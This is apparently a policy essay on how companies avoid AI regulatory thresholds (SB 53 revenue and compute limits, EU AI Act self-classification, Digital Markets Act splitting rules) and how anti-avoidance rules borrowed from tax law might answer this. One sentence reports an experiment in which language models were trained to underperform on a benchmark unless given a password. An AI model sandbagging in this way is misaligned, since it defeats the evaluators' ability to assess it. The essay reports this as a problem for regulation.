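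SB 53 requires a developer to add its affiliates' revenue to its own, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. The $500 million limit counts all revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI, as the critical post *More on SB 53* points out. This makes the limit hard to escape by moving AI sales to another part of the group, but it treats a retailer with a small AI laboratory as a large developer if the laboratory trains a big enough model. New York's RAISE Act will use the same figure.

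There are still ways around the revenue limit:

- A large company could fund an independent laboratory and take an exclusive licence to its models without controlling it. The definition sets no percentage at which control begins, so a 45% stake might or might not count.
- A laboratory could sell through a partner. If customers pay $800 million and the partner keeps 40%, the laboratory might report revenue of $480 million, though an authority could argue that the full $800 million was its gross revenue.
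- A new company could raise billions from investors and train a very large model before it has much revenue. It would stay below the upper level without any restructuring.

California also applies the revenue limit only to developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations. A company with $50 billion in revenue and a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations has none of these duties, so a company can avoid them by staying under the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. A rule that covered developers above either threshold would prevent large companies from doing this, but it would also cover those that have only small, harmless models.

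### Precise rules and open standards

Legislators could avoid fixed figures and require, for example, "reasonable precautions" for "dangerous" models. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares these approaches. The content of a rule, such as a fixed threshold, is settled before people act, whereas a court or authority decides what a standard requires when it later judges what they did. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards usually cost more to apply because each company has to work out what the law requires and an authority has to do so again later.

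The comparison therefore depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule costs €5 million to write and €2,000 for each company to apply, while a standard costs €500,000 to write and €20,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper overall if the number of companies is more than

(€5,000,000 − €500,000) / (€20,000 − €2,000) = 250.

These figures are invented, but they suggest that precise rules are better suited to hiring tools, which thousands of employers may use, than to the most advanced models, of which there are only dozens. Frequent updates make rules less attractive, because legislators have to redo some of the drafting each time.

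Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice of how detailed to make a law. A single-number threshold covers the wrong cases largely because it is simple, although people often make this complaint about rules in general. The 2023 chip rule added performance density and became harder to game, yet exporters could still calculate in advance whether they needed a licence.

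A standard gives companies no exact figure to design around, but they can game it in other ways. If the law requires only precautions that are reasonable given their cost, a company can exaggerate the cost, which it knows much better than the authority does.

Bright lines let companies know in advance whether the duties apply, and they have other advantages that may be worth some gaming. A small company can check a number without paying for a legal opinion, and officials have less room to favour one company over another. Gaming can also be easier to see. Anyone could calculate from Nvidia's specifications that the H20 was just below a limit, but outsiders can't see whether a company's managers honestly thought their precautions were reasonable. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to consider similar points when it recommends changes, including whether developers can know in advance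 that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

A bright line is easier to game when firms can cheaply change the measured quantity without reducing the risk. The case for a bright line is fairly good for chips, because the density rule made it expensive to stay under the limit. It is much weaker for a rule that only requires a human signature, which costs a firm very little.

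## Who classifies a system, who must prove it, and rules against avoidance

Some thresholds will remain easy to avoid however well legislators draft them. Legislators can still decide who classifies a system and who has to prove that it falls outside the rule. They can also let an authority disregard arrangements that a company made mainly to escape the rule's duties.

### The provider, an outside assessor or the authority

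A provider knows its own system best and can classify it in an afternoon, but it may save €400,000 by deciding that the duties don't apply. Yew and colleagues call this the AI Act's "self-grading loophole" and suggest that the EU consider requiring independent third parties to carry out risk assessments. They note that the Act's preamble limits outside assessment for now because assessors have little experience with AI.

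Outside assessment of every system is expensive for what it finds. Suppose that the providers of 1,000 hiring tools claim an exemption, 100 of them wrongly, and that an assessment costs €15,000. Assessing every tool costs €15 million, or €150,000 per wrong claim, even if the assessors miss none. An authority could instead pick the 200 tools whose advertising fits the exemption least well. If 60 of those turn out to be wrongly classified, it has spent €3 million, or €50,000 per wrong claim, though it has missed the other 40. (These figures are invented.)

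Requiring outside assessment can also cause delays. In 2017 the EU tightened its rules on medical devices, most of which need such an assessment before sale. The EU had so few approved assessors that legislators postponed the deadlines for complying with the new rules in 2023.

An assessor that the provider chooses and pays also has a reason to be less thorough. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German assessor, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The assessor visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never inspected the business records. In a 2017 case about PIP, the EU's Court of Justice held that assessors had no general duty to make unannounced visits, although they had to act on signs of a problem. An authority could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning the assessor and fixing the fee,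 but a provider could still prepare the system for the test. In an experiment that Yew and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to do badly on a benchmark unless the prompt contained a password.

Classification by an authority avoids the fee problem but needs a lot of staff. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law on very large online platforms, works this way. Companies report when a service passes the law's thresholds, and the European Commission then has 45 working days to decide whether to designate them as "gatekeepers" subject to the law's duties. In November 2025 Apple reported its advertising and maps services and argued that neither was an important gateway between businesses and consumers. The Commission agreed ten weeks later, according to its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

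That pace is manageable with seven gatekeepers and 23 services. If each system took an official ten working days, classifying 2,000 hiring tools a year would occupy about 90 people, two and a half times the Commission's evaluation staff for AI models in mid-2026. For most AI systems, it is probably more practical for providers to classify first and for the authority to check suspicious cases, assigning an outside assessor where it lacks the expertise.

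### Registers, records and the burden of proof

An authority can only pick out suspicious systems that it knows about. The AI Act requires a provider to register a system when it claims an exemption, but not when it decides that the system has no listed use. Legislators could close that gap by tying registration to something outsiders can see, such as the sale of software that processes job applications. Every seller would have to register its product as covered, or as excluded for a stated reason. Failing to register would itself be a breach, which would remove most of the null compliance problem among sellers. The drawback is that sellers of harmless products, such as interview schedulers, would also have to fill in a short form.

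A register does not show what happens inside an employer or a bank, so the law would also have to require records of human review. Useful records would include what the reviewer could see, when they opened the file, what they thought before seeing the software's output, and what they finally decided. Software can log most of this easily, although doing so means monitoring the reviewers. Since time spent on a file proves little, an authority would still need to test some cases itself.

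Whether a company keeps good records depends a lot on who bears the burden of proof. A company that must prove its review was real loses without records, but if the authority must prove that the review was token, a company with careless reviewers is better off not having any. The Amsterdam court in effect put the burden on Uber, which could not show that its Risk team had made a difference.

Under the DMA, a company whose service passes the thresholds is presumed to be a gatekeeper unless it proves that it is an exception. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged the European Commission's approach and lost at the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. Its appeal was still pending when the Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reviewed the law in April.

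Placing the burden of proof on companies can be unfair to a small company that has done nothing wrong but can't afford to prove it. A fixed form of proof would help. For instance, an employer might satisfy the authority by providing the logs of 100 rejections that the authority picks at random.

### When gaming stops paying

A company that cares only about money will stop gaming a threshold when

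probability of detection × loss if detected > saving.

The loss includes any fine and the cost of complying late. If the saving is €400,000, the condition gives very different results at detection rates of 5% and 25%.

| Chance of detection | Total loss needed | Fine needed if the company must also comply late | Turnover at which a 3% fine is that large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €8 million | €7.6 million | €253 million |
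| 25% | €1.6 million | €1.2 million | €40 million |

The last column matters for small and medium-sized companies, whose fines under the AI Act for breaching the main duties cannot exceed 3% of turnover. A company with a turnover of €50 million risks at most €1.5 million, which is enough to deter it at a detection rate of 25% but far too little at 5%. To deter a company with a turnover of €20 million, the detection rate would have to exceed 40%. Since legislators are unlikely to raise fines for small companies fivefold, registers and records are a more promising way to deter these companies.

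The calculation assumes that the company has broken a rule and that the authority always imposes the maximum fine. If the company's arrangement keeps to the letter of the law, there is no fine, and at worst the company has to comply after all. The expected loss is then the detection rate times €400,000, which is always less than the €400,000 saved. Fines therefore cannot deter avoision unless another rule makes the arrangement unlawful.

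### The Digital Markets Act's rule against splitting

One such rule is Article 13 of the DMA. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets a size test, such as EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, and has a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company could try to stay under the user thresholds by dividing one service into several. Article 13(1) forbids companies to split services "through contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to circumvent the thresholds. The Commission can still designate a company that does this, so the split doesn't help the company avoid regulation even if it is never fined. The Commission can also demand information when it suspects a split.

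In the best-known case of a company asking the European Commission to count related services separately, Apple said that it ran five app stores, for iPhones, iPads, Macs, watches and televisions, and that only the iPhone store passed the thresholds. It made a similar argument about three versions of its Safari browser. In *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023), the Commission counted the stores as one service and the browsers as another, because people used each service for the same purpose on every device. Apple's own developer agreements referred to a single "App Store".

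The decision quotes Article 13 as part of the legal background, but its reasoning rests on the stores' common purpose. The Commission therefore did not have to show why Apple had separate stores, which would have been difficult because most of them existed long before the law. The General Court of the European Union upheld the result in July 2026 (*Judgment of the General Court*). It mentioned Article 13 as one reason why the Commission may consider every relevant factor when deciding whether several services are really one. Apple gained little from the delay, because its duties had applied since March 2024.

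The Commission accepted that Apple's operating systems were separate services, since each one controls a different device. The iPad's system was below the thresholds, but the Commission designated it in April 2024 after investigating its importance to businesses. In November 2025 it opened similar investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which are also below the thresholds. The power to designate services below the thresholds may be more effective against gaming than Article 13, because the Commission doesn't have to prove intent to circumvent the rules.

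Meta's online marketplace is a harder case. In July 2023, shortly before its designation, Meta limited how many advertisements each user could post. It later removed business users, and in April 2025 the Commission released the service from the law because it had had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. If the businesses really left, the marketplace stopped being a gateway for them and the threshold worked as intended. But according to *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace* (Bion, 2026), the 2023 change also eliminated the criterion for identifying business users. A trader who continued under a personal account could then drop out of the count without leaving the platform. The General Court annulled the original designation in June 2026 because the Commission had not properly examined the change, so an authority that suspects gaming still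 has to examine what the company did.

Yew and colleagues recommend similarly specific clauses for the AI Act. Legislators would state that a system stays within the Act when a company adds a layer of human decisions or ordinary software on top of it, even if that layer sits outside the EU. Technical standards would define what counts as open source, which benchmarks to use, and how to count compute when training is spread over many devices. Without a rule for counting compute, a developer that trains this way might say it couldn't tell that it had passed the threshold. Clauses like these give companies clear notice, but they only stop tricks that somebody has already thought of. Yew and colleagues also suggest that technical standards might clarify the Act's scope. This seems doubtful, because a standard can explain how to meet a duty but can hardly extend the law to new systems.

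### General rules in tax law

Tax authorities have had the same trouble with specific clauses, so many countries have added a general anti-avoidance rule. This rule lets the authority cancel the tax benefit of an arrangement that no specific clause covers.

In EU law, the idea grew out of the courts' doctrine of abuse of rights. In the Emsland-Stärke case, a German company exported potato starch to Switzerland, collected an export subsidy, and brought the goods straight back. Although the company had met the formal conditions for the subsidy, the Court of Justice held in 2000 that the authorities could reclaim the money if the payment defeated the purpose of the rules and the company had created the conditions artificially in order to get it. In the Halifax case in 2006, the court applied the doctrine to value added tax.

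EU Directive 2016/1164 requires every member state to have a general rule against corporate tax avoidance. Under this rule, the tax authority must ignore an arrangement if one of its main purposes is to gain a tax advantage that defeats the object of the law and if it is "not genuine", meaning that it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality.

The UK rule, from 2013, is deliberately narrower. An arrangement is abusive only if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax provisions. Under this "double reasonableness" test, a judge who thinks an arrangement unreasonable must still let it stand if someone else could reasonably disagree. The tax authority bears the burden of proof and must first ask an independent advisory panel for its opinion, which the courts must consider.

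Some evidence suggests that such rules change behaviour. Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, studied companies in countries that introduced or strengthened such a rule and found that tax avoidance fell significantly. It fell most among companies that had previously avoided the most tax, and in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof. This is consistent with the argument for putting the burden on whoever claims an exclusion, though countries that do so may differ in other ways too.

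The effect of a general anti-avoidance rule is hard to separate from the effects of other changes a government makes at the same time. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, followed 517 Chinese firms from 2006 to 2010 and found less avoidance after China introduced its rule in 2008. But China also tightened and consolidated its tax law that year, and they attribute the fall to that legislation. Researchers can at least compare a company's tax with its profits, but no equivalent figure exists for the duties a company should have had under an AI law.

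### What a rule for AI would have to prove

A general rule for AI thresholds could borrow most of its structure from tax law. The authority would need to show that

1. the duties would have applied without the arrangement
2. escaping them was one of its main purposes
3. the risk is about the same as it would have been without the arrangement.

The third point, which replaces the "tax advantage", is the hardest because risk can't be measured in a common unit the way tax is measured in euros. Franck and Peitz (2023), in *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge*, offer a method that might help, though they wrote it for another part of Article 13, which forbids gatekeepers to undermine duties they already have. The authority establishes what effect the original rule was meant to have, works out what effect the suspicious practice has, and then asks whether the practice brings about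 the result the rule was meant to prevent.

Their main example is the ban on platforms stopping businesses from selling more cheaply elsewhere. A platform would be circumventing the ban if it ranked businesses lower in its search results for doing so, because they would again be afraid to cut their prices. Switching to advertising for its income would not be circumvention, even if the ban prompted the switch, because businesses would remain free to set their prices.

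An authority could probably win a case against the New York employer that merged two hiring criteria so that its software's score no longer had the largest weight. The merger changes no applicant's total and has no other obvious purpose, so the case could succeed even under the double reasonableness test. A case against a developer that distils a large model into one trained with just under 10²⁵ operations would be much harder to win. The authority could test whether the distilled model is as dangerous as a model above the threshold, but the developer would answer, truthfully, that small models are cheaper to run.

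Nvidia's purpose in designing the H20 would be easy to prove, but a sensible person could easily think it reasonable to sell a chip that met the government's published limits. That is probably the right result under a general rule against avoidance, and it means that such a rule would not have made up for a badly chosen limit.

### Objections and possible replies

An anti-avoidance rule would reduce legal certainty. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, a company would no longer know that 9 × 10²⁴ was safe. The double reasonableness test limits this uncertainty by confining the rule to clear abuses. Legislators can also add safe harbours, which are conditions that guarantee a company is outside the rule. For example, an employer might be safe if time-stamped logs show that its recruiters recorded every decision before they saw the software's score. A safe harbour is itself a threshold, so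 its conditions should be hard to fake.

Punishing a company under a vague rule raises a more serious problem, because people should be able to tell from the law what they can be fined for. In Halifax, the Court of Justice said that a finding of abuse should lead to repayment rather than a penalty, which would need a clear legal basis. Franck and Peitz think companies can in principle be fined for circumventing the DMA's duties, because the DMA itself prohibits this. But they also think a company could still argue in a particular case that it had no fair warning.

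Without a penalty, though, the rule again has trouble meeting the deterrence condition, because a company that only has to comply late loses little by trying. Even under the UK's penalty, which has been 60% of the tax advantage since 2016, a company with no other costs would gain on average from avoidance if the detection rate were below 62.5%. One solution is to fine companies for breaching clearer duties, such as registering a system or keeping logs of human review. These duties leave little doubt about what a company must do, so an authority can fairly punish a missing or false record even where it could only cancel the underlying arrangement.

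A general rule also gives officials discretion, which they might use against unpopular companies. An independent panel like the UK's would make that harder, particularly if it published its opinions, as the UK panel does, without naming the taxpayer. For AI, the panel would need engineers as well as lawyers, and many qualified engineers work for the companies concerned.

Small companies would feel the uncertainty most, because they can't easily pay for legal opinions. An advance ruling, in which the authority says before launch whether it considers a design covered, could replace some of that advice if it were quick and cheap. But companies may not ask for one. Under the DMA, gatekeepers can request a formal decision on how to comply with certain duties. The European Commission reports that none had done so by April 2026, although several had complained that the law was unclear. Gatekeepers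 can get informal guidance from officials instead, and the formal decisions are public. A company with a doubtful exclusion would have even less reason to ask, because asking would draw the authority's attention to it.
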